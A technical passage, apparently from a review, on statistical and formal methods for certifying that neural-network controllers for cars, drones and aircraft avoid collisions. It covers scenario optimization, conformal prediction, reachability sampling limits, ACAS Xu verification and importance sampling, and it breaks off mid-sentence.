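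The batch size comes from *scenario optimization*. This method replaces a requirement on every possible case with the same requirement on N randomly drawn cases, and then bounds the probability that a new case violates it. Here the requirement is that every colliding state has a learned value of at most c, and c is the only unknown. The theorem that Lin and Bansal use requires

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

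They chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which N is 75,683. Such a small β is practical because, by the zero-failure rule, raising confidence from 99% to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ takes only eight times as many runs.

The algorithm removed 26% of the learned safe set for the three cars. It had removed 0% and 10% in two single-car problems, which suggests that the learned function was less accurate with nine variables. Lin and Bansal then drew a million new states from the remaining set, and five of them led to collisions. By the exact binomial bound, this check alone supports a collision probability of at most 0.0013% at 99% confidence, far below the 0.1% in the algorithm's own certificate. It also shows that the remaining set can contain states that lead to collisions even when the final batch has none. At a rate of five in a million, about two in three batches of 75,683 states would have none.

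### Half the runs are enough

The formula requires more runs than necessary. When the tester draws the final batch, c is already fixed, so the set under test is fixed too, and the zero-failure rule applies directly. For the same ε and β, that rule requires 36,823 clean runs, slightly less than half of the formula's 75,683. The general theorem also covers problems where the tester uses the same samples to pick the solution, but Lin and Bansal don't do this in their last round.

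The proof accounts only for that last round. But the tester does not know in advance which round will be the last, so the rounds need the same kind of correction as repeated looks at a growing sample. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the states above the current cut-off lead to collisions. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a fresh batch from this set is clean with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. If the tester allows at most M rounds, the probability of ever accepting such a set is at most M(1 − ε)^N. To keep this below β, each batch needs

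N ≥ ln(M/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

With ten rounds allowed, each batch needs 39,125 runs. Lin and Bansal used 75,683, and with batches of that size the chance of accepting a bad set in any one round is about 10⁻³³. Their certificate therefore still holds after the correction, and even over a million rounds the total chance of accepting a bad set would stay below their β.

### Accepting some collisions

A single bad state can determine the cut-off. If the network assigns a very high value to a state from which the policy collides, the algorithm removes every state with a lower value, including many safe ones. Larger batches give a stronger certificate, but they are more likely to contain such an outlier, which shrinks the set of states the certificate covers.

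In 2023, Lin and Bansal presented a version that tolerates collisions but gives a larger ε. The tester chooses a cut-off, draws N states above it, simulates them and counts the k collisions. The certificate is the Clopper–Pearson bound for k failures in N runs. Lin and Bansal derive it from a scenario theorem that allows the tester to discard k of the N sampled constraints.

For the three cars, accepting some collisions was worthwhile by most standards. A set that passed without a collision covered 0.56 of the state space, with a collision probability of at most 1 in 100,000. By accepting some collisions, Lin and Bansal raised the coverage to 0.81, a 45% increase, but the bound on the collision probability rose to 26 in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the vehicles would start in the added states and how serious a collision would be.

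The run with 731 collisions used this method. Its sample size, N = 3,684,118, is exactly what the zero-failure rule requires for ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, so here Lin and Bansal did not use the factor of two from their earlier formula. At β = 10⁻¹⁶ the bound is 0.0265%, not much above the 0.021% at 90% confidence, because the collision rate in a sample this large is unlikely to be far from the true rate.

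In the same paper, Lin and Bansal also derive the bound using *conformal prediction*, a machine-learning method for putting error margins on predictions. In its "split" form, the tester computes a score for each example in a held-out sample, discards the highest few scores, and takes the largest remaining one as a threshold. A new example then scores at or below the threshold with a known probability. Lin and Bansal use −J as the score, so every collision has a score of zero or more. Discarding the k collisions leaves a negative threshold, and any run at or below it is free of collisions. Averaged over all samples the tester could have drawn, a new run avoids collision with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

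An average over samples does not protect a tester who happens to draw a misleading one. For a k fixed in advance, the share of new runs at or below the threshold varies from sample to sample and follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With k = 731, nine samples in ten give a share of at least 99.979%, which is the 0.021% bound seen from the other side. The match is exact, because a standard identity turns the Beta distribution into the binomial sum behind the Clopper–Pearson bound. (In a real test, k comes out of the sample instead of being fixed beforehand. The Clopper–Pearson argument allows for that and gives the same number.)

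Lin and Bansal prove that any split conformal problem is a scenario problem in which the highest scores are the discarded constraints, so the two methods are always equivalent. Agreement between a conformal certificate and a scenario certificate computed from the same rollouts is therefore not additional evidence of safety.

### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results

The 2023 theorem applies to a single set chosen before sampling. A tester will want to try many cut-offs and keep the lowest one that passes, since it gives the largest set. Choosing among cut-offs this way raises the same problem as picking the best of many policies, and the union bound solves it in the same way.

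Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, answer this question for a single wheeled robot that must be able to retreat past obstacles to a safe region. They fix a list of P cut-offs in advance, test each one with an error probability of β/P, and keep the largest set whose cut-off passes. In an offline test with 15,000 samples per cut-off, 22 of 41 cut-offs passed.

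When the robot discovers a new obstacle, the network predicts a new safe set, which the robot has to certify while driving. Drawing a separate batch of samples for each of the 30 candidate sets would take too long, so the method draws one batch from the largest set and reuses it for the others. This works because the sets are nested, so the samples that fall within a smaller set are a random sample of that set. The 30 results depend heavily on each other, but the union bound holds even for dependent results.

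In a check on 4,000 random obstacle maps, the robot failed twice, both times by missing the deadline for reaching the safe region. It never hit an obstacle. Correcting for multiple cut-offs adds few clean runs here, and would add proportionally fewer at Lin and Bansal's β of 10⁻¹⁶. At that β, testing 100 cut-offs raises the number of clean runs needed for each by an eighth.

### Teaching the network where its policy fails

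Accepting collisions does not help much if the network ranks states badly. The best ranking would order states by J under the learned policy, which is the clearance the policy actually achieves from each state. A simulator can compute J for any state, so Lin and Bansal retrain the value network on simulated values of J. The original policy still steers, and the retrained network only determines which states belong to the safe set.

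Retraining weights optimistic errors a thousand times more heavily than cautious ones. A separate validation sample is then used to select the version of the network whose highest value for any colliding state is lowest. The certificate requires another new sample.

For the three cars, retraining raised the certified volume only slightly at ε = 10⁻⁴, from 0.782 to 0.8, with the most visible change where the third car sits between the other two. The method helped more where the original network was poor. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, the original network had no certifiable set at the same ε, while the retrained one had a set covering 0.19 of the state space.

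### Certifying a small region during flight

The methods described so far certify one large set of states before the vehicles start. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) adds small certificates that a drone computes as it flies. The test is a simulated race in which one drone has to overtake another and pass through a gate first. The joint state has 12 variables, three for position and three for velocity per drone. The opponent follows a fixed rule that takes it to the gate at high speed.

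The overtaking drone must also stay out of the air that the opponent's rotors push down. It must keep a horizontal distance of at least 0.45 metres when the two are at equal height, and at least 0.63 metres when it is one metre below the opponent.

Before the race, a global certificate gives a conservative set of safe states. Smith and colleagues draw pairs of nearby starting states, apply the controls computed for one state to both, and record how far the two trajectories drift apart. They then subtract the largest drift, suitably scaled, from the margins along a simulated trajectory. If the result is positive, neighbouring starting states should also be safe. They use ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, for which they state N = 158.

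The proof of this global certificate has a weak point. Smith and colleagues bound the drift at each time step separately, with a 10% allowance each time, but then treat the bounds as if they all held together with a single 10% allowance. In the general scenario formula, the 1 in ln(1/β) + 1 is the number of unknowns. Their rollouts have 30 steps, so treating the drift bound at each step as an unknown would give an N of about 740. The drifts at successive steps are closely related, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

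The local certificate covers states that the global one leaves out. When the drone is outside the global safe set, the method finds the nearest point on the set's boundary and draws a ball around that point. It runs simulations from 158 starting states in the ball, shrinks the ball to exclude any that fail, and repeats until a batch has no failures. If the drone's current state lies inside the resulting ball, the learned policy keeps control. Otherwise, a slower planner steers the drone back towards a certified region.

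This is Lin and Bansal's algorithm with a radius in place of a cut-off, and it raises the same question about repeated rounds. Smith and colleagues say that their theorem covers only the final batch and leave a certificate for the whole adaptive procedure to future work. The union bound already provides one for the local balls. If more than 10% of a ball's states fail, a batch of 158 contains no failures with probability at most 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over ten thousand rounds, the total would still be below β = 0.001.

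A more serious limitation is that ε bounds the share of failures among states drawn uniformly from the ball, which is not how the drone arrives at its states. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the certificates as a guide for switching between controllers. An allowance of 10% is also very loose for a collision test. They chose it to keep the number of simulations manageable during flight, but an average decision still took 126 milliseconds, longer than the drone's 100-millisecond control step. In 500 simulated races, the combined system succeeded more often than any controller they compared it with.

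### Newer networks on two-vehicle problems

The share of the state space a tester can certify depends mostly on the network, and training methods have improved since *DeepReach*. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids derivatives altogether. To find the best control, its method simulates one short step with each control at its upper and then its lower limit, and compares the network's values for the resulting states. It also divides the horizon into windows, with a separate network for each. It trains the last window's network first, corrects it against rollouts, freezes it, and uses it as the end condition for the window before.

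In one test by Feng and colleagues, two cars have eight seconds to pass a stranded vehicle in opposite directions on a narrow road. The joint state has ten variables, and one controller again steers both cars. Over a horizon this long, errors in the late windows can carry back into all the earlier ones. In 100,000 rollouts from ordinary starting positions, with the cars at opposite ends of the road and moving slowly towards their goals, the policy failed 286 times. When they used one network for the whole horizon instead of separate windows, the success rate fell from 99.71% to 9.32%.

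They compare methods by *verified volume*, the share of the state space that passes the 2023 test with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. At this β, the 286 failures give an upper bound of about 0.41% on the failure rate, which is below ε, so the set of ordinary starting positions passes as a whole. A reinforcement-learning method labelled 99.97% of the same positions as safe, but its policy succeeded from only 3.5% of them, and no part of its safe set could pass the test.

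The new method verified 3.76% of the entire state space, while two earlier methods verified none. The figure is low mainly because success is impossible from most random states, such as those where a car is heading for the stranded vehicle at high speed. The policy succeeded from 5.32% of all states, and the certificate covers roughly 70% of those.

Feng and colleagues also tried a problem small enough to solve on a grid, in which a car has to avoid another vehicle that steers to hit it. The state has only four variables, which cover the relative position, the relative heading and the car's speed. In 20,000 rollouts, 206 starting states that the learned function classified as safe ended in a collision, compared with 1,569 for the grid solution. The grid solver did worse because it handled sharp changes in value between neighbouring states poorly. Safe sets computed on a grid therefore need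 to be checked with rollouts, as those from a network do.

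## Why can a strong statistical result still miss a collision?

Suppose a learned policy for the three steering cars collides from every starting state in one region of the nine-dimensional state space. The region is a tenth as wide as the sampled range in each coordinate, so it fills 10⁻⁹ of the volume. Lin and Bansal accept a set of starting states after 75,683 uniform samples without a collision. The chance that any of those samples falls in this region is about 0.0076%, so the test will almost certainly miss it.

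Three cars that leave the same charging stations every morning could still start inside the region every time. If positions range over a square two metres wide and headings over the full circle, the region spans 20 centimetres in both directions and 36 degrees of heading for each car. The certificate would remain true, because it applies to uniformly drawn starting states, and almost none of those lie in the region.

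### Wide regions with little volume

A violation bound ε limits the volume of the colliding states but only weakly limits their width. In n dimensions, a box that fills a share ε of the volume can span ε^(1/n) of the range in every coordinate.

| Violation bound ε | One car (n = 3) | Two cars (n = 6) | Three cars (n = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6% | 22% | 36% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.2% | 15% | 28% |

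*Width, as a share of the range in each coordinate, of the largest box of colliding states that the bound allows.*

The number of runs needed for a given ε does not grow with the number of vehicles, but each added vehicle widens the region of collisions that the same ε can miss. For three cars, ruling out a box of collisions a tenth as wide as the range in each dimension would take ε = 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion collision-free runs at 99% confidence.

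Many dangerous regions are larger than this box, because most collisions involve only two cars and the third can be almost anywhere. A region that confines two cars to a tenth of the range in each of their six combined coordinates, and leaves the third car free, fills 10⁻⁶ of the volume. 75,683 samples would still miss it about 93% of the time.

Moving all three cars sideways together doesn't change the distances between them, so a situation that is dangerous for purely physical reasons recurs all over the plane and is easier to find by sampling. But a network that takes absolute positions as inputs can make an error in one part of the plane and not in another, and this symmetry doesn't make a collision caused by such an error easier to find.

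### How far an estimate can be from the true set

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between probability and geometry. The *reachable set* contains every state a system can be in at time T, given a set of possible starting states. A tester simulates N independent runs and estimates the reachable set from their final states. If the true set includes any collision states, a collision is possible.

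The usual guarantee limits the probability that a new run ends outside the estimated set, but not how far outside it ends. Suppose 99.99% of runs end with the vehicles at least a metre apart, and the rest end with them 0.2 metres apart. An estimate that leaves out the second group misses a probability of only 10⁻⁴, but it overstates the smallest separation by 0.8 metres and fails to show the collision.

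Liu and colleagues measure the error by the *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. To connect it with probability, they need four assumptions:

- The set of starting states has n dimensions and the same volume as a ball of radius R.
- This set has no thin parts or sharp spikes. Every point in it lies in some ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set.
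- The equations of motion are Lipschitz with constant L, so two states a distance d apart separate at a rate of at most L × d. Over a time T, the distance between two runs therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- The density of the starting distribution is nowhere in the set less than a fixed fraction ρ of the uniform density.

Let r be the largest error the tester will accept. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed in the worst case is of order (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ. More exactly, if R is at least 4r₀, r is small enough compared with e^(LT)r₀, and

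N < (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2β)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

then every method of estimation fails on some system that meets the assumptions: its error exceeds r with probability greater than β.

The proof uses two balls of starting states, each with a small hole in a different place. The motion expands all distances by a factor of e^(LT), so a hole of radius slightly more than 2re^(−LT) grows to slightly more than 2r. No estimate can then be within r of both reachable sets. But a run can distinguish the two cases only if it starts where the other ball has its hole. That region occupies about (2r/(e^(LT)R))ⁿ of the volume, a fraction that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

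If R is five times r, the motion stretches distances by at most a factor of two, and β = 0.01, then e^(LT)R/r is 10. The formula then requires at least 30,600 runs for two cars (n = 6) and 3.8 million for three (n = 9). Doubling the horizon raises the stretching factor from two to four, and the requirements rise to about 2 million and 2 billion runs. In all four cases, 459 collision-free runs are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the collision probability is at most 1%.

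The lower bound is a worst-case result about recovering a whole set from independent samples, and estimating a single collision probability is much easier. Many systems are also easier than the worst case. According to Liu and colleagues, the difficulty for a particular system depends on the least likely neighbourhood of radius r in its reachable set. If a run ends there with probability γ, it takes about 1/γ runs to see one that does. The theorem does not strictly apply to the three steering cars, because their policy switches abruptly between full left and full right. Two almost identical states can get opposite steering, so no finite L exists.

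Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state dimensions. According to their fitted curves, halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs in four dimensions and 65 times as many in eight. A search that moves the starting states towards unusual outcomes reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to this search because its samples are not independent, but the number of runs needed still rose with dimension.

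The starting distribution matters too, even when it can produce every state. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues drew a million starting states from a disc of radius 1. One estimator's average error was 0.007 when they sampled uniformly and 0.18 when they used a density that fell steeply to zero at the rim. A collision test that draws most of its starting states near typical positions is likewise less accurate at the edge of its range.

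### Many encounters and uneven risk

A small collision probability per encounter can still mean many collisions. If real encounters follow the starting distribution, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day could average one collision a day and still satisfy a bound of ε = 10⁻⁴ per encounter. To lower the bound to one collision per million encounters at 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4.6 million runs without a collision.

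The average also doesn't show where collisions happen. If 1% of all encounters in a warehouse take place at one blind corner, 1% of those end in a collision, and the policy never fails elsewhere, the overall collision probability is 10⁻⁴ per encounter. But a robot that has 100 encounters at that corner has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

A test of the whole warehouse is weak evidence about the corner. At 99% confidence, bounding the collision risk at 10⁻⁴ takes 46,050 collision-free runs, but only about 460 of them would take place at the corner, enough to bound the risk there at 1%. The tester can do a separate 46,050 runs at the corner, but only after recognising it as a special case. Plots showed such a trouble spot in Lin and Bansal's undertrained one-car network, but a tester has no such plot for a system with nine variables.

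Random disturbances can hide a risk in the same way. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but these came from one evaluation run, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. When Teuber and colleagues analysed the network mathematically, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The failures need particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when each gust is random. The risk may be small if gusts really are independent and uniform, but it could be much larger if they tend to persist in one direction.

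### Collisions after the end of a run or between two checks

Even a run that starts in the dangerous region may end without a recorded collision. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* uses a one-second horizon, so two cars that start more than 1.45 metres apart cannot collide during a run under any policy. If a tester draws the positions of two cars uniformly from a square four metres wide, about 71% of the pairs start at least that far apart. Including these pairs reduces the measured collision rate to less than a third of the rate among the pairs that could collide.

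Chaining short runs together to cover a longer encounter can still miss a collision. A ten-second encounter contains ten one-second stretches, but only the first begins in a state drawn from the starting distribution. The policy produces the starting states of the other nine, and it may steer the cars into states that the test rarely sampled.

Extending the horizon takes more computation and still leaves later collisions undetected. For the three cars, a tester could count a run as a success only if the centres of the cars' right-hand turning circles are more than 1.34 metres apart at the end. The cars can then keep circling forever without touching, so the result extends beyond the horizon, provided that they actually switch to circling. The discs that vehicles reserve under the Generalized Roundabout Policy are based on the same idea.

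The simulator's time step causes a different error. A simulator usually computes positions and checks distances only at separate instants. If two of the cars drive straight at each other, they are within the collision distance for 0.42 seconds. With checks every half second, the simulator could record a distance of 0.3 metres twice in a row, even though the cars drove through each other between the two checks.

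A safety margin removes this error. The distance between two cars changes by at most 1.2 metres per second, and every moment is within half a time step of a check. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the true distance can be at most 0.06 metres less than the smallest recorded one. If the tester counts every run with a recorded distance of 0.31 metres or less as a collision, the count will include every run with a real collision in the model. It will also include a few near misses, so the resulting bound is cautious.

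### Collisions in an early aircraft system

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions that a large random test would probably have missed. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. An early version kept its advice in a very large table, which its developers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks receives the intruder's relative position and heading and both aircraft's speeds, then advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

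Most earlier work on these networks had verified single outputs, such as whether a network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead. Bak and Tran wanted to know whether the aircraft actually avoid each other in closed loop. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The coarsest division had 1,267,200 cells.
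2. For each cell and each possible advice, compute exactly which states lead into the cell one second later.
3. Round these states to points on a grid, run the network at each point, and keep only the states for which it gives that advice.
4. Repeat, one second further back each time, until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the range at which the system switches on.
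5. If a chain of states reaches that range, simulate the encounter with the original network and no rounding. If no collision follows, make the cells smaller and search again.

Rounding replaces infinitely many inputs with a finite list, so the method can run the network instead of analysing its layers. If every chain ends, the system with rounded inputs is safe.

The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice at once, both speeds were constant, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Even so, the search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The slower aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back. Less than a minute later, the two were 254 feet apart. In another case, which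 lasted 159 seconds, the advice changed from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. The angle to the intruder had just jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

For comparison, they ran random simulations under the same assumptions, with starting states drawn uniformly over the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

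In the second situation, about 93% of batches would contain no collision. By the zero-failure rule, a collision-free batch of 1.5 million puts the collision rate below about three in a million at 99% confidence. That bound would be correct, since the measured rate was about one in 21 million, but the network would still steer some aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions.

The collisions found by random simulation were also similar to each other. At equal altitude, all of them involved an intruder faster than 927 feet per second and an aircraft slower than 453. The backward search found collisions with an intruder at 390 feet per second and, in another case, an aircraft at 882. A developer who fixed only the collisions from the random runs would have left these unfixed.

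The system's developers had earlier simulated 1.5 million encounters modelled on real flights, with sensor noise, and estimated the collision risk at about 10⁻⁴. Bak and Tran point out that such a figure does not show whether the noise or the network caused the collisions. Evaluators also usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as this one did when it turned the slower aircraft back.

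### What a proof leaves open

Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs never leads to a collision in part of the operating range, where the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but it relies on the same ideal assumptions and checks for collisions only at whole seconds. At top speed, two aircraft that meet head-on cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so a check once a second would miss more than half of such passes. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to all times. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines its reachable states for ACAS Xu over entire time intervals, so its analysis includes the moments between whole seconds, but only up to a fixed time horizon.

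A tester who relies on simulation can reply that a proof also describes a model. Teuber and colleagues object that methods based on rounding analyse only a substitute for the real system. Bak and Tran suggest deploying the substitute. If an aircraft also rounded its inputs in flight, the proof would apply to the controller it uses, though the aircraft would probably perform slightly worse.

Teuber and colleagues avoid both the rounding and the fixed horizon. They start from a rule, already proved safe, that states which actions are acceptable in each situation, and then prove that the network always chooses one of them. Each acceptable action leads to another situation that the rule covers, so the guarantee has no time limit. They applied the method to networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend when an intruder is in level flight. For two of the eight kinds of previous advice, they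 proved that the network's next instructions never cause a collision. This proof excludes cases where the network declares the aircraft clear of conflict. For the other six kinds, they found thousands of regions with unsafe advice. In one example, the network switched its advice from climb to descend, and the aircraft collided six seconds later.

Letting the intruder climb or descend revealed collisions even after the two kinds of advice that had passed. The proof was correct, but it covered only intruders in level flight.

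Most proofs also assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this matters for image classifiers, using a verified tool to certify that small changes to an image could not alter the network's answer. For three normally trained networks, rounding broke these certificates only when the permitted change was about two millionths or less, which is too small to matter in practice. Murray then added very large numbers inside one network that cancel in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of the 9,549 test images that the tool certified now had a false certificate. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an ordinary network but a serious one if an attacker can edit its weights. A rollout avoids the problem if it runs the network with the same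 arithmetic as the vehicle.

Scale is a greater obstacle. Teuber and colleagues compared their method with four tools that track a system's possible states forward in time. The task was to keep one car from hitting the car ahead, with only two variables, distance and relative speed. The tools had to check only 0.009% of the states. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, and the other three proved nothing. The new method took about two minutes to cover almost all the states for an unlimited driving time, leaving only very short distances to an emergency brake. But it needs a rule that someone has already proved safe, and the largest network it had handled contained 270 neurons. The network in Lin and Bansal's one-car example has 1,536 neurons and uses sine functions, which the software does not support.

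Collisions are easier to miss with more vehicles because there are many more situations to cover. Bak and Tran used 1.27 million cells to describe two aircraft at the moment of collision. Adding a third aircraft anywhere in range, with any heading and speed, would multiply that number by more than 100 million at the same resolution.

Proof can also show where a network needs more training in simulation. Teuber and colleagues' first network for the car-following task chose unsafe actions in about 3% of its input space, and their analysis listed every such region. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the simulated runs in those regions. After two rounds of this training, the proof succeeded everywhere except at very short distances.

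## How can rare collisions be found and counted with fewer runs?

Random simulation finds rare collisions if it runs long enough. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated a car at a four-way intersection that another vehicle entered from the north, south, east or west. The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following rule, using noisy measurements of the other vehicle's position and speed. They collected 5,020 collisions from roughly 800 million simulations run over three weeks.

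Their simulator completed about 440 runs a second. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck in a more detailed simulator, which took 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 800 million runs would take about 1,200 years.

Measuring a small collision probability p takes many more runs than showing that it is below some limit. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, divides the square root of the observed rate's variance, p(1 − p)/N, by p to get the relative error:

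relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

Estimating the collision probability p with a relative error of 10% takes N = 100(1 − p)/p runs, or about 100/p. That is a million runs for p = 10⁻⁴ and 100 million for p = 10⁻⁶. Showing only that p is at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs, all free of collisions. For either value of p, the tester expects to see about 100 collisions while making the 10% estimate. A method that produces more collisions per run can therefore eliminate most of the runs, provided that the tester can correct for deliberately raising the collision rate.

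### Drawing dangerous cases on purpose

*Importance sampling* makes this correction with weights. Suppose the warehouse's only dangerous place is a blind corner, where 1% of all encounters happen and each has a 1% risk of collision, so p is 10⁻⁴. The tester starts half of the runs at the corner and draws the other half from the whole warehouse as usual. Corner encounters now make up 50.5% of the runs instead of 1%, so the tester gives each collision there a weight of 0.01/0.505, or 0.0198. In 20,000 runs the tester expects 101 collisions, whose weights add up to about 2, so the estimate of p is 2/20,000, or 10⁻⁴. The relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need a million runs to match it.

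In general, let f(x) be the density of the starting distribution and g(x) the density from which the tester actually draws, called the *proposal*. (If noise also affects the outcome, x includes the noise.) Let c(x) be 1 if the run from x ends in a collision and 0 if not. Each run contributes c(x) times the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and the estimate of p is the average contribution. Its expected value is

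∫ (f(x)/g(x)) c(x) g(x) dx = ∫ c(x) f(x) dx = p

because g cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that can produce every collision that f can produce.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless in a single test if the weights vary widely. Suppose collisions in the rest of the warehouse add a total probability of 10⁻⁴, so that the true p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who doesn't know this starts 99.9% of the runs at the corner. In a test of 20,000 runs, only about 20 start elsewhere, and the chance that any of those ends in a collision is 0.2%. In the other 99.8% of tests, the estimate is close to 10⁻⁴, half the true value, and the 200 or so collisions at the corner make it look accurate to within 7%. When a test does include a collision elsewhere, that collision has a weight of 990 and raises the estimate to about 5%. The average over all possible tests is correct only because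 these rare, very high estimates offset the usual low ones.

The best proposal would draw only collisions, each in proportion to its probability. Every weight would then equal p, so the estimate would have no variance. But to build this proposal, the tester would already have to know p and every state that leads to a collision. Practical methods try to approximate it, and Corso and colleagues point out that these methods need many examples of failures to learn from.

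### A certificate from weighted runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn weighted runs into a certificate. They start from a candidate safe set, usually computed with a simplified model of the vehicle, and bound the probability that a run from it fails in a more accurate simulator:

1. Run simulations from the candidate set and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at each starting state along with its own uncertainty. Choose most new starting states where the prediction is uncertain or close to the boundary between success and failure, and some at random.
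2. Enclose the predicted failures in a convex region. The uniform distribution over this region is the *surrogate*, with density s(x).
3. Draw N new starting states. Each comes from the surrogate with probability α and from the original distribution with probability 1 − α.
4. Simulate each one. A failure contributes its weight, and a success contributes zero.
5. Compute the average Z and the sample variance V of these contributions, and from them the bound.

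The mixture in step 3 prevents the enormous weights of the warehouse example. The weight is

w(x) = f(x) / (α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x)) ≤ 1/(1 − α)

since dropping αs(x) from the denominator can only make the fraction larger. With α = 0.5, no run can count for more than two failures, even if the surrogate misses the place where it happened.

The binomial bound doesn't apply, because the contributions are no longer just zeros and ones. Dietrich and colleagues instead use the *empirical Bernstein bound*, which holds for any independent values within a known range and gets tighter when their observed variance is small. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

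ε = Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

This is the last line of their proof. The theorem as stated puts the last fraction inside the square root, which doesn't follow from the proof.

In their first test, a car has to brake in time to avoid hitting the car ahead. They computed the candidate set for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. In 100 million plain runs, 0.845% of the starting states led to a collision. The region they learned lay close to the edge of the candidate set. As N grew, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound from plain sampling shrank in proportion to 1/√N. For large N, the weighted bound loses this faster rate because some runs still come from the original distribution and end safely, which keeps V above zero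 and lets the square-root term dominate.

The second test was a quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to stay between two heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143, against a true rate of about 0.0137. The improvement is small and may be slightly overstated. With these settings, the formula adds at least 0.0002 to the estimate even if the surrogate produces only failures, so the bound should be about 0.0139 or more. The learned region also missed some of the failures. The runs needed to learn it are in addition to the million, since the theorem requires a proposal that is fixed before the N runs begin.

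### When no collision turns up

If none of the N runs fails, Z and V are both zero and only the last term remains:

ε = 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

For 27,000 clean runs, β = 0.01 and α = 0.15, this gives 0.054%, about three times the 0.017% that the binomial bound gives for the same number of plain runs. With α = 0.5 it gives 0.092%. A tester can get a tighter bound by applying the binomial bound to the failure probability under the mixture. Every starting state is at least 1 − α times as likely under the mixture as under the original distribution, so p is at most 1/(1 − α) times the failure probability under the mixture. For α = 0.15 this gives 0.020%, still slightly worse than plain sampling.

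The last term also matters when collisions do occur, if they are rare. In the warehouse where only the corner is dangerous, p is exactly 0.01%. The following bounds assume that the number of collisions equals its expected value and that half of the weighted runs start at the corner:

| Number of runs | Bound from weighted runs | Binomial bound from plain runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.137% | 0.042% |
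| 1 million | 0.0129% | 0.0126% |
| 10 million | 0.0104% | 0.0108% |

*Upper bounds on the collision probability at 99% confidence.*

Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed for a good estimate by a factor of 50, but it hardly helps to certify the whole warehouse. Runs at the corner show only how dangerous the corner is. The tester still has to rule out collisions in the other 99% of encounters, which takes ordinary runs in the rest of the warehouse.

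### Approaching a collision in stages

*Subset simulation* represents a rare event as a chain of more frequent ones, and it doesn't need a learned region. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how likely buildings are to fail in earthquakes. For example, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but each head has a probability of ½, which is easy to measure.

For the three steering cars, the intermediate events are near misses. Let b₁ > b₂ > … > bₘ be a series of clearances above zero. Since J is the lowest clearance in a run,

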